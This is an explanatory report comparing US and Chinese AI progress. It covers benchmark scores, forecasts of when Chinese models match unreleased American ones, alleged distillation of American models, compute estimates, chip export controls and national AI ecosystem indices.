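Kimi K3.1 Pro's best result was again on office work. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* rates models on tasks from 44 occupations by comparing pairs of results without showing which model produced them. In late November, Kimi was third with 1,856 points, behind Claude Opus 5.5 with 1,866 and a model from Meta with 1,857. The margins of error are about 26 points either way, so these three were effectively level. Fable 5.2 was sixth with 1,830, and Alibaba's new Qwen4 Max was seventh with 1,809.

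Yet Kimi was 12 points behind Opus 5.5 on the Artificial Analysis index in late October. Version 5.0 of that index does not include GDPval-AA. Office work of all kinds counts for a quarter of the score, and coding and science together count for half.

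## What does comparing released models leave out?

The comparisons so far date each model from its release. But a model can exist for months before its developer releases it, and some strong models never go on sale. Test scores also don't show how a model got its abilities. If Chinese labs owe part of their progress to American models, the present gap is a poor guide to how large it would be without those models.

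### Models the public can't use

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and restricted it to selected organisations. scaling01 notes that Anthropic's staff had been using a version since 24 February, though possibly not the one it later announced. The public got a model of about the same strength, Claude Fable 5, on 9 June. This advance could therefore be dated to February, April or June, a range of 15 weeks.

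Delays in both countries affect the gap:

actual gap = measured gap + American delay − Chinese delay

If American labs hold a model for three months before release and Chinese labs hold theirs for one, a five-month gap between releases means the Chinese model was finished seven months after the American one.

The American delay in this formula is the delay in releasing the older model that the Chinese one has matched, so a very strong model inside an American lab today may make little difference to the backward-looking gap. On the ECI, the first released American model to beat Kimi K3 was GPT-5.4 Pro, which came out on 5 March. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview, which was stronger than both, nine days earlier. Counting from then lengthens Kimi's gap only from 4.4 months to 4.7. OpenAI must also have had GPT-5.4 Pro for some time before releasing it, but how long is not public.

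Withheld models matter more for the size of the American lead and for how long China will need to close it. Axios reported on 24 November 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI both had internal models far more powerful than their public ones. Many employees doubted that the companies could release them safely.

A lab also gets less use from a model it can't control. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have delayed OpenAI by weeks to months.

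Outsiders know much less about unreleased Chinese models. Chinese labs tend to publish quickly. Even when Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's parameters for two weeks in August, it had already announced the model.

In September, three US agencies accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on data from Claude Fable 5, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Moonshot announced Kimi K3 37 days after Fable 5 came out. If the accusation is true, Moonshot was still training Kimi K3 during those 37 days, so it can't have held back the finished model for longer than that. But other companies, such as Alibaba or ByteDance, could have stronger unreleased models.

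### When will a Chinese model match Mythos Preview?

The July forecasts of 8.6 and 11 months by scaling01 start from an estimated score for Mythos Preview. Epoch AI had not scored that model, so scaling01 estimated its ECI score at 161 by converting a score from Anthropic's own version of the index. scaling01 then fit straight lines through the scores of past Chinese models and extended them to 161.

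| Trend line | Reaches 161 | 90% range | Months after 7 April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best Chinese models | 7 March 2027 | 28 December 2026 to 18 June 2027 | 11.0 (8.7 to 14.4) |
| Z.ai | 31 December 2026 | 24 October 2026 to 21 April 2027 | 8.8 (6.6 to 12.5) |
| Moonshot | 23 December 2026 | 7 November 2026 to 22 February 2027 | 8.6 (7.1 to 10.6) |

The forecasts conflict, because if Moonshot gets there in December, so does China, and the March date for the country as a whole is wrong. The country's date is later because its trend line rises more slowly than the lines for its two fastest-improving labs. But scaling01 picked those labs after seeing their results, and a lab that has just improved quickly may not keep up the pace.

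The ranges are also too narrow, because they treat the score of 161 as exact. The 90% interval scaling01 gives for it is 158 to 166. Moonshot's scores have been rising by 13.8 points a year, and at that rate it would reach 158 in early October 2026 and 166 in early May 2027.

At the start of December 2026, none of the three central dates has arrived, so the forecast has not failed. The ECI scores published since July have hardly changed the forecast. scaling01 put Kimi K3 at 4.5 points behind Fable 5. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* (2026), from the Washington think tank SCSP, later put the gap at five points.

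Newer Chinese models have matched Mythos Preview or later American models on some tasks: GLM-5.3 on one hacking test and Kimi K3.1 Pro on office work. Neither result shows that a Chinese model has reached 161 on the ECI.

The forecast also assumes that whatever has driven Chinese progress will continue. This assumption is less certain if part of the progress came from studying American models, since American labs are now withholding their best ones.

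### How distillation works

To distil a model, a developer sends it many questions and trains a weaker model on the best answers. The stronger model is called the teacher and the weaker one the student. If the teacher writes out its reasoning, the student can learn a method as well as the answer. The teacher can also grade the student's own attempts.

Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents on using US models to train Chinese ones. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), which carries the Reuters report, describes one project from November 2024. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had a second OpenAI model translate them, and assembled 10,750 training examples in two languages, which they used to improve Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. The team could then reuse the examples without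 paying OpenAI again, which is much of the attraction for labs short of computing power.

Distillation is legal, and companies routinely do it with their own models. scaling01 thinks Anthropic probably made Fable 5 by distilling Mythos Preview. The dispute is over distilling a competitor's model without permission, which OpenAI and Anthropic restrict in their terms of use.

A lab that depends on distillation can look close to the frontier without being able to advance it. Suppose a lab needs five months to learn what it can from each new American model. It will stay about five months behind however fast American labs advance, so its backward-looking gap will be the same as that of a lab that does all its own research but started five months late. The two would diverge only if new American models stopped coming, because the lab that relies on distillation would then stall while the other kept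 improving.

The Shanghai researchers similarly warned that relying too much on their own method could stifle original work and leave developers dependent on other companies' breakthroughs.

No real lab fully fits the first description. AsiaOne notes that distillation can't reproduce everything a leading model can do, and that a developer using it still needs advanced computing power.

### The accusation and the replies

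On 8 September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai) of distilling American models on an industrial scale. CyberScoop quotes the agencies as calling distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy.

According to SecureWorld, the agencies allege that the companies have taken billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, using pools of accounts and resellers that hide who is asking. MiniMax reportedly switched to a new Claude model within 24 hours of Anthropic releasing it.

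The agencies believe that the Chinese government probably knew, but SecureWorld points out that they give no direct evidence of state direction. The agencies also link DeepSeek's campaign to its R1 and V3 models, and the American models they list for DeepSeek include GPT-5 and Grok 4. But R1, the release that made DeepSeek famous, came out in January 2025, before either of those American models existed, so those two could have helped only with DeepSeek's later versions.

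Anthropic gives the most specific numbers, attributing at least 44.8 million exchanges with Claude to four of the companies. SCSP lists more than 28.8 million for Alibaba, 13 million for MiniMax, 3.4 million for Moonshot and 150,000 for DeepSeek, and cautions that nobody has independently verified the numbers.

Moonshot had China's best models in July 2026, even though Alibaba and MiniMax had higher distillation counts. This suggests that the amount of distillation doesn't determine how good a model is, but it is only weak evidence against the agencies, because the counts cover different periods and leave out GPT, Gemini and Grok. A small number of well-chosen questions may also improve a model more than millions of ordinary ones.

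China has answered in three ways:

- At talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against theft of intellectual property but made no commitments, a US official told Reuters.
- Later that month the commerce ministry turned the accusation around. CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026) quotes it as saying that "many American artificial intelligence enterprises have distilled Chinese models".
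- In September the foreign ministry called the agencies' accusations "groundless" and credited China's progress to self-reliance, as Osmonbekov reports in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (2026).

The first answer is true but doesn't address the alleged use of false accounts. The second may also be true, but American labs can't have reached the frontier by copying models that were behind it.

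### How much of the progress does distillation explain?

A US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed and called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Some critics of the Chinese labs also describe it as a partial cause. Dmitri Alperovitch, co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, called theft by distillation "part of the reason" for China's rapid progress, according to Just Security.

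Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a congressional committee in April that distillation was a serious problem but could improve a model only to a limited extent. Chan cites Chinese labs' published research as evidence that they also make progress on their own. For example, DeepSeek developed a form of attention, the mechanism a model uses to relate each piece of text to the others, that needs less computation, and Z.ai adopted it. Brendan Burke, an analyst at the research firm Futurum, told Osmonbekov that Chinese algorithms had made attention calculations about ten times less complex.

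A method like this is strong evidence of original research, because a lab can't get it by collecting answers from a competitor's model. Those answers don't reveal how the model works inside. But the method mainly explains how Chinese labs train and run large models cheaply. It doesn't show where those models learned to write software or plan long tasks, the skills the agencies say the companies wanted.

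The timing of the progress is some help. SCSP reads approximate values off Epoch AI's chart of the ECI:

| Date | American lead in ECI points |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | about 26 |
| January 2025 | about 3 |
| November 2025 | about 9 |
| Later comparison of Fable 5 and Kimi K3 | 5 |

Most of the narrowing happened before January 2025, but the agencies say the distillation campaigns began in late 2024. The gap then widened during 2025, when DeepSeek, Moonshot and others were allegedly distilling on a large scale. This timing is hard to reconcile with the claim that distillation is the main reason the gap has narrowed since 2023.

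The claim is more plausible for two shorter periods. DeepSeek's R1 cut the lead to three points, and David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. The lead also shrank between November 2025 and the summer of 2026, a period that includes the weeks when Anthropic says Alibaba was most active. Without distillation, the gap might have widened even more in 2025. SCSP warns that benchmark scores can't separate China's own progress from what it gained by distilling.

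scaling01 looked for a trace of distillation in the speed of progress. On the Artificial Analysis index, Chinese labs have improved faster than American ones since some time between August and October 2025, despite having less computing power. Distillation could explain this, but so could heavy training for the skills that the index tests. Catching up may also just be easier than leading, because the leader has already shown what works. scaling01 does not consider the result a good estimate of when large-scale distillation began.

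### Is Kimi K3's weakness at hacking a trace of distillation?

The Decoder suggests that distillation could explain why Kimi K3 was near the frontier in coding but far behind in hacking. Anthropic's safeguards block advanced hacking requests, so a lab that trained on Claude's answers would get plenty of programming examples but very few examples of attacks. The British and American testers switched these safeguards off for the American models, so they measured a skill that Moonshot could hardly have copied.

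This is The Decoder's interpretation. UK AISI and CAISI tested what Kimi could do and made no finding about how it learned to do it.

The idea fits Kimi's hacking results but not its other main weakness, research mathematics, which American developers have no reason to block. A simpler possible explanation for both results is that Kimi is weaker on the hardest problems in any subject. Moonshot may also have put less effort into hacking than into the coding and office skills it could sell.

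GLM-5.3 also counts against the idea. The agencies accuse Z.ai of distilling GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Yet a month after Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 did much better than Opus 4.8 on the same hacking test, according to the Japanese institute's corrected results. A model that outperforms the one it was allegedly distilled from must have learned some of the skill in another way, for example by training on tasks that a computer can mark automatically.

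A better test would use several subjects that American safeguards block and several that they don't, all equally difficult. If models from the accused labs were consistently worse on the blocked subjects, and models from other labs were not, distillation would be the most likely explanation.

### What if American labs slowed down?

By autumn 2026 the heads of several American AI companies had called for "pacing" the frontier. Parrack defines this as deliberately doing frontier AI research more slowly than possible while continuing to deploy AI. The usual objection is that China would catch up.

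tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, argue that the present gap can't settle this. What matters is how large the gap would be if the United States slowed down, and that depends on where Chinese capability comes from. They divide it into two parts:

- **Home-grown capability** comes from China's own computing power, talent and data.
- **US-derived capability** comes from smuggled chips, distillation, training tasks bought from American suppliers, espionage and returning researchers, and the use of American models as research assistants.

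A hypothetical example shows why the division matters. Suppose the United States leads by seven ECI points and both countries improve by 14 points a year, so China is six months behind. Then suppose American labs slow to seven points a year.

| Share of Chinese progress that depends on the American pace | Chinese progress after the slowdown | Time until China catches up |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14 points a year | 1 year |
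| Half | 10.5 points a year | 2 years |
| All | 7 points a year | Never |

China starts six months behind in all three cases, so measuring that gap more precisely would not help anyone choose between them.

The table assumes that Chinese progress slows as soon as American progress does. In practice there would be a delay, because a lab that is seven points behind still has a lot to learn from models already on sale. If American companies slowed their research but kept selling their best models, China could continue distilling them and close much of the gap before it ran out of things to copy. To prevent that, American labs would also have to stop the distillation.

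tilmanr and Schaeffer single out distillation for this reason. They think it plausibly contributes a lot and is easier to fix than the other sources. The agencies have proposed some fixes, such as sharing intelligence between companies and secretly giving worse answers to suspicious accounts. SecureWorld warns that a company could easily mistake a large legitimate customer for a distiller. The fix would also have to work against nearly every Chinese lab at once, because a lab that succeeds and publishes its model's parameters passes on much of what it gained to the rest.

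The two parts are also hard to separate. Moonshot needed chips and skilled engineers to use Claude's answers, so if it did distil Fable 5, the resulting skills depended on those resources as well as on the answers. If we added up what Chinese labs would lose without each ingredient, the total could easily exceed 100%. Neither list includes the advantage a trailing lab gets from seeing in American products which ideas are worth pursuing, and no security measure will prevent that while the products are on sale.

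Parrack's figures allow a rough check on the size of the home-grown part. Parrack estimates that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese counterpart, and that this would make its research about 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally capable. OpenAI's ECI scores have risen by 14.3 points a year. At Parrack's ratio, a Chinese lab working alone should gain about 7.5 points a year, but Moonshot's scores have risen by 13.8.

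Something else therefore accounts for nearly half of Moonshot's pace. If it is distillation or the ease of following a leader, Moonshot would eventually slow down along with the Americans, but not if it is more efficient research. Efficiency could plausibly be a large part of it. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* describes efficiency as the main way for labs with little computing power to stay competitive, and notes that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in a year as MiniMax and Z.ai combined.

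Chinese labs can't distil the models that Anthropic and OpenAI are withholding, which will provide a partial test of how much Chinese progress derives from American models. If Chinese scores level off near those of the best released American models, that share is probably large. If they keep rising at their previous pace and pass those models, most of the progress must be China's own.

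## How much computing power does each country have, and does it decide the gap?

The United States has about seven times as much AI computing power as China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records to estimate that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. Yet the best Chinese models were about six months behind on average between January and August 2026.

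Compute is a common measure of future capability because it limits how large a model a lab can train, how many experiments it can run beforehand and how many users it can serve afterwards. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI split its compute in 2025 about evenly between developing models and serving users.

Jordan Schneider, founder of the newsletter ChinaTalk, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Real AI Race Isn’t About Models. It’s About Compute* that compute will matter more than a lead in models in the long run. Rivals can copy or steal models, methods and data, but a country can use only as much AI as its chips can run.

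### China's share of the world's compute

Researchers usually measure compute in H100-equivalents. They divide the number of calculations a chip can do per second by the figure for the H100, a chip that Nvidia began shipping in 2022. The unit can be misleading because it leaves out memory and software. Nvidia's H20 counts as 0.15 of an H100, but its fast memory arguably makes it better than the H100 for running models for users.

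Estimates of China's share run from 5% to 15%:

- **Just over 5%.** Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) counts the Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips that Chinese companies had bought by the end of 2025. It relies on sales estimates and company accounts, and leaves out smuggled chips and chips rented abroad.
- **About 10%.** Epoch AI's customs-based estimate covers chips that have entered China since 2022 and those that China made itself.
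- **About 14%.** ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* includes smuggled chips and those that Chinese companies rent abroad. It arrives at 2.8 million H100-equivalents out of a world total of 20 million, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million.
- **15%.** *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) gives China's share of the performance of the supercomputers in its dataset, which covers only a fraction of the world's capacity.

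Much of the difference between the estimates comes from what they count. ChinaTalk's total includes about a million H100-equivalents rented abroad. Without them, it would be 1.8 million, or 9% of the world's compute, which is close to the customs figure.

ChinaTalk made a second estimate by working out how much compute China would need to train and run its models. The two methods gave similar totals, which is reassuring, but the second relies on rough guesses, including that Chinese companies' use of AI models through developers' services is about 40% of the American level.

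### Chip output and spending

China's share of new compute is smaller than its share of the existing stock. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, will produce 1.5 million of them in 2026, while Nvidia will produce 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are also far more powerful, so the estimates in H100-equivalents are 880,000 for Huawei and 23 million for Nvidia. That puts Huawei's output at less than 4% of Nvidia's, or at most 6% if all the uncertainties in Epoch AI's estimates fall in Huawei's favour.

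Epoch AI estimated Huawei's chip output from the memory it could get, since memory is the scarcest part. Huawei could make about 750,000 chips with a slower type of memory that Chinese suppliers produce in bulk, 430,000 with foreign memory it had stockpiled or smuggled by 2025, and 320,000 with newer supplies of fast memory. The exact mix is uncertain, but the total matches a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million chips.

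Counting other Chinese chipmakers would not raise China's total much, because Huawei accounts for more than three-quarters of the Chinese-made compute in ChinaTalk's estimate, ahead of Alibaba, Cambricon, Hygon and Baidu. Shipments of Google's own AI chips reached about 800,000 in a single quarter, more than half of what Huawei makes in a year.

The spending gap has widened too. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research firm Rhodium Group, adds up individual companies' investments. It finds that American AI firms spent five times as much on data centres as Chinese firms in 2022 and 2023, and ten times as much in 2025. These totals are probably more reliable than the chip counts, because large companies publish their accounts. But the totals understate the gap in compute when Chinese firms buy from Huawei, because at the prices Epoch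 AI assumes, a dollar spent on Huawei's best chip buys less than a third of the calculations it would buy from Nvidia.

### Export controls and the H200

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Nvidia responded by designing chips that stayed within the rules. The H800 calculated as fast as the H100 but had slower links to other chips, and Nvidia could sell it until the government tightened the rules in October 2023. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese customers bought about 1.5 million of the next chip, the H20, before sales stopped in April 2025. The United States also restricts sales of advanced chipmaking machines and, since December 2024, of the fast memory that AI chips need.

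After meeting President Xi Jinping in 2025, President Trump said that approved Chinese customers could buy the much stronger H200, and in January 2026 the US government began reviewing export applications one by one, as Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports. The chips passed through the United States so that the government could collect a 25% tariff, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

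China then delayed the trade by telling its technology companies to use Nvidia hardware only in their overseas operations, although the export terms required them to use their H200s inside China. In July a US official told Congress that exports so far had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) reported that China was by then preparing to allow limited purchases to relieve a shortage of chips for training.

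ByteDance and Tencent received the first deliveries of Nvidia H200 chips in August. Each company's American licence reportedly covered up to 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside the Chinese mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). That meant keeping them in Hong Kong, which doesn't have the electricity to run them (Tom's Hardware, *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*).

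On 17 November 2026, a day after Washington issued new export rules, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping the chips to China. She gave no reason. Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion worth in the quarter to 25 October. At $30,000 each, that would be 80,000 chips, or about a month of Huawei's output, measured in H100-equivalents.

Unrestricted sales of Nvidia's H200 chip could have mattered much more. The Council on Foreign Relations calculates that three million H200s in 2026 would have given China an amount of compute that its own factories could not produce in a year until at least 2028. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, says the H200 takes up manufacturing capacity that Nvidia needs for newer chips, so each one exported reduces US compute by more than it increases China's.

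So far, the controls seem to have deprived China of more compute than they have led it to make. The main argument against them is that they push Chinese customers towards Chinese chips, and Huawei did nominally overtake Nvidia in 2025 as the largest source of compute in China. But this was largely because official Nvidia sales had paused, and Huawei's output is still tiny compared with Nvidia's. Goujon and colleagues report that leading Chinese developers have repeatedly described access to compute as a core constraint.

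### How Chinese companies get around the shortage

ChinaTalk's estimate shows how much of China's compute comes from each source:

| Source | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |

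Renting is the largest source of computing power and among the least certain. American rules do little to stop a Chinese company from using chips in a foreign data centre over the internet, and ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba all have access to large sites in Southeast Asia. ChinaTalk doubts that companies can use these chips for large training runs because of the delay in sending data to and from China. One reader replied that delay shouldn't matter much, and that China's limits on exporting user data are probably a bigger obstacle. The reader seems right about delay, because the heavy data traffic in a training run is between chips in the same building.

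Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled computing power is higher than ChinaTalk's, at 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Researchers infer the total from known cases, so one new case can change the estimate a lot. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 after news of one alleged plot involving $2.6 billion worth of chips. Trade records provide a separate clue. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of such exports to China.

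Stockpiles have helped Huawei in particular. A teardown of the Ascend 910C, its leading chip in 2025, found processors made in Taiwan and memory from South Korea. Before the memory controls took effect in December 2024, Chinese firms bought more than ten million stacks of fast memory from abroad, enough for one to two million Ascend chips. Epoch AI expects this memory stockpile to run out in 2026.

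### Where Chinese chips fall short

Huawei's best chip of 2026, the Ascend 950, does about half as many calculations per second as Nvidia's H100, which is four years older. One reason is that SMIC, the Chinese company that makes Huawei's processors, can't buy the most advanced chipmaking machines. SMIC's best process fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, while the Taiwanese process behind Nvidia's newest chips fits 224 million.

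Manufacturing yield, the share of chips that work, is also a problem. Defects are scattered across the silicon, so a larger chip is more likely to contain one. In a simple model the yield is e^(−*dA*), where *d* is the number of defects per square centimetre and *A* is the chip's area. With 0.2 defects per square centimetre, the yield would be 26% for a processor of 665 square millimetres and 45% for one of 400 square millimetres. Huawei shrank its processors by roughly this much between the 910C and the 950, probably to get more working ones from SMIC.

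Goujon and colleagues show that the number of processors SMIC can make for Ascend chips depends heavily on yield. In 2027, it could make enough for 1.2 million chips if yields are poor and it uses a quarter of its advanced capacity for them, or more than six million with a 50% yield and half the capacity.

Each processor also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), memory chips stacked beside the processor to feed it data quickly. Three companies, two South Korean and one American, control the world market. China's main producer, CXMT, is only starting to make HBM in volume. Epoch AI estimates that with Chinese HBM alone, Huawei's output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Smuggling in ten times as much HBM as China supplies to Huawei would raise that to only 11%.

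Huawei has adapted by making two versions of the Ascend 950. One, with slower memory, is meant for reading a user's request, which takes a lot of calculation. The other, with HBM, is meant for writing the answer, which requires the chip to fetch the model's parameters repeatedly.

Huawei is most competitive in connecting chips. Nvidia links 72 chips in a rack so that all of them can exchange data at full speed at once. Huawei already sells a system that links 384 chips and plans one that links 8,192. The larger system could make up for weak chips on some work, but its network can't carry full-speed traffic between all the chips at once. Congestion may delay data travelling between distant chips and leave processors idle.

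Good software can reduce this waste by keeping most traffic between neighbouring chips. Huawei's software, CANN, is years behind Nvidia's CUDA, which has improved through long use by the leading labs. As more Chinese labs use Huawei's chips, they will find faults and help fix them. But Epoch AI expects Chinese labs to keep preferring Western chips for training for at least the next few years.

### Training and running models on Chinese chips

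Running a model is easier than training one because an operator can spread users' requests over many small groups of chips, while a frontier training run needs tens of thousands of chips to work together for a long time. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's chips but could not complete a run, even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia's.

Chinese chips already run popular models and are beginning to power training, according to Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape*. In the best-known case, Meituan says it trained LongCat 2.0, a trillion-parameter model, on 50,000 Chinese chips, a claim that Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines. If the chips were as powerful as Huawei's 910B or 910C, the cluster had the computing power of 17,000 to 38,000 H100s. That would be a small part of a leading American lab's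 compute, but enough to show that large training runs on Chinese chips are possible.

Models trained on Chinese chips are not yet the norm. China's highest-scoring models of 2026 came from Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba, and Chinese labs still use Nvidia's chips when they can get them. The shift to Chinese chips has been gradual even for running models. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, found in an earlier report that DeepSeek still generated most of its output on Western hardware.

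### Why is the gap in models only months?

Lin Junyang, a leading developer of Alibaba's Qwen models, has said that American labs have far more compute than Chinese ones. If so, it may seem strange that Chinese models are so close behind.

The gap in computing power is smaller between leading labs than between the two countries, which is part of the answer. Parrack's ratio for leading labs is 3.5 to one, half the national ratio of seven to one. At the end of 2025, the five leading American labs together used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, less than a third of the world's compute. Many of the other chips in the United States serve cloud customers or run other kinds of AI.

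Compute also grows so fast that a large gap in compute can equal a lag of only months. OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled each year, from 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 to 1.7 million two years later. At that rate, a lab with 3.5 times less compute than OpenAI is 11 months behind it in compute. The table also shows the lag if compute grows more slowly, at 2.5 times a year, the recent rate for the compute in new AI chips.

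| American advantage in compute | Lag at fourfold growth | Lag at 2.5-fold growth |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 to 1 | 11 months | 16 months |
| 7 to 1 | 17 months | 25 months |
| 10 to 1 | 20 months | 30 months |

The measured lag in models, about six months, is shorter than any of these. If compute grows fourfold a year, a six-month lead corresponds to having twice as much. Chinese labs with 3.5 times less compute than American labs therefore perform as if they had half as much, so they seem to get about 1.75 times as much out of each unit. This rough calculation suggests that the puzzle is smaller than the national totals imply.

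Better methods explain some of the difference. A Chinese lab today may have as much compute as an American lab had 11 months ago, but it can use techniques invented since then. Because compute is scarce in China, labs there also have a strong reason to save it, as DeepSeek did by developing a form of attention that needs less. But when a lab publishes a method like this, American labs can use it too, and they have more chips to run it on. Efficiency therefore explains how Chinese labs reach a given level better than it explains why American labs don't pull further ahead.

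Knowing which ideas already work probably saves more compute. In 2024 OpenAI used most of its research compute for experiments rather than the final training of its models. Suppose a leading lab uses 80 units of compute for experiments and 20 to train its next model. A follower that already knows which ideas work might need only 10 units for experiments, so it could train an equally large model with 30 units in total instead of 100. Distillation can reduce the total further.

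It is harder to judge how serving users affects the compute each lab has left for developing models. If OpenAI used half of its 1.7 million H100-equivalents for research and training, that would be about 870,000. A Chinese lab with 3.5 times less compute would have about 500,000 in all. If it used 80% of that for research and training, OpenAI would have 2.2 times as much compute for developing models, but if it used 25%, OpenAI would have seven times as much. Publishing a model's parameters lets other companies pay to run it, which leaves the lab more compute for research. But Epoch AI's estimates of how labs use compute cover only American labs, so nobody can say with confidence which case is more accurate.

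The history of the gap is also evidence that compute alone does not decide it. Goujon and colleagues note that Chinese firms narrowed the gap in models while the gap in infrastructure grew. But new data centres take time to build and fill with chips, so much of what American firms bought in 2025, when they outspent Chinese firms ten to one, would not have affected models released by the middle of 2026. Nvidia's expected output for 2026 alone is larger than the world's total stock of AI compute at the end of 2025. If most of that output goes to American labs and Chinese labs' compute grows more slowly, the lag should lengthen, unless following the leaders takes even less compute than it does now.

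Compute has a more direct effect on how much AI a country can use. Schneider pointed out that serving a model to many users takes far more compute than training it, so China could match the best American model and still be unable to run it as widely. The podcast's host, Sebastian Mallaby, replied that this matters less for open-weight models, because American cloud companies can run Kimi K3 on their own chips. A chip shortage in China therefore does little to stop Chinese models from taking customers abroad from OpenAI and Anthropic, but it limits how much AI Chinese companies and researchers can use.

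## How are whole national AI ecosystems compared?

A country's AI ecosystem includes its compute, labs, energy, talent, capital and users. Several organisations have tried to sum up whole ecosystems in a single score. Stanford University's latest ranking gives the United States 78.60 points out of 100 and China 36.95, according to Outlook Business' *India Ranks Third Globally in Most Vibrant AI Hub*. A Chinese state institute gives the United States almost the same score, 78.44, but gives China 60.49, according to 刘 (2026), in *《全球人工智能创新指数报告2026》发布*.

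Both rankings put the United States first. They disagree about whether China is a distant second or a fairly close one.

### From indicators to a single score

Stanford's ranking comes from its Global AI Vibrancy Tool, which compares 36 countries. Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues (2024), in *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool*, used 42 indicators, from patents to internet speed, and grouped them into eight pillars such as research, the economy and infrastructure. The calculation has three steps:

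1. Put every indicator on a scale from 0 to 100. The country with the highest value gets 100, the country with the lowest gets 0, and a country with the value *x* gets 100 × (*x* − lowest) / (highest − lowest).
2. Take a weighted average of the indicators in each pillar.
3. Take a weighted average of the pillars.

The weights can decide who comes first. In 2023 private investors put $67.2 billion into American AI start-ups and $7.8 billion into Chinese ones, but China had nearly three times as many new AI patents as the United States. If the lowest country is close to zero on both indicators, China scores about 12 for investment and the United States about 35 for patents. A ranking built from these two indicators alone would look like this:

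| | Investment | Patents | Total if investment counts for 60% | Total if investment counts for 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 100 | 35 | 74 | 55 |
| China | 12 | 100 | 47 | 74 |

The United States leads if investment counts for more than about 42% of the total, and China leads if it counts for less.

The default weights in Stanford HAI's *Global AI Vibrancy Tool* are based on the judgement of four senior team members, who each proposed a set. The tool uses the median, but users can choose their own weights. In the 2024 edition, having a national AI strategy was worth 4.4% of a country's score. Typical internet speed was worth 3.7%, the same as the number of notable AI models the country had produced. None of the 42 indicators measured how capable those models were.

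Changing the weights would not easily put China first in the full ranking. Fattorini and colleagues also calculated three narrower indices from the 2023 data, and the United States led all of them, scoring 79 to China's 53 on innovation and 59 to China's 27 on economic competitiveness. Weights matter more lower in the ranking, where only nine points separated the third country from the tenth.

Scaling makes every score relative to the leader. If investment in start-ups doubles in China but triples in the United States, China's investment score falls by a third.

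Averaging also lets a strength make up for a weakness. A country that scores 90 for electricity and 10 for chips gets the same average as one that scores 50 for each, even though a data centre needs both electricity and chips. Multiplying the two scores and taking the square root would give the first country 30 and the second 50. This matters for China, which has plenty of electricity and too few chips.

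Missing data probably lowers China's score too. For 2023, the tool lacked about seven of the 42 indicators for China and one for the United States. It fills each gap with the median across all countries, which is likely too low for a country that usually ranks near the top. Some of the other indicators measure China poorly. The education pillar counts only degree programmes taught in English, and several talent indicators come from LinkedIn, which closed its app in mainland China in 2023. Fattorini and colleagues gave less weight to pillars with poor coverage to limit the distortion.

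The American lead of 30 points in the 2024 edition is not comparable with the 42-point lead in the 2025 edition because, according to AI Spectrum India, Stanford cut the number of indicators from 42 to 23. The data in Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues' *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool 2025* stop at the end of 2024, just before DeepSeek released R1. Stanford HAI planned another update by the end of 2026.

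### Why China does better in a Chinese index

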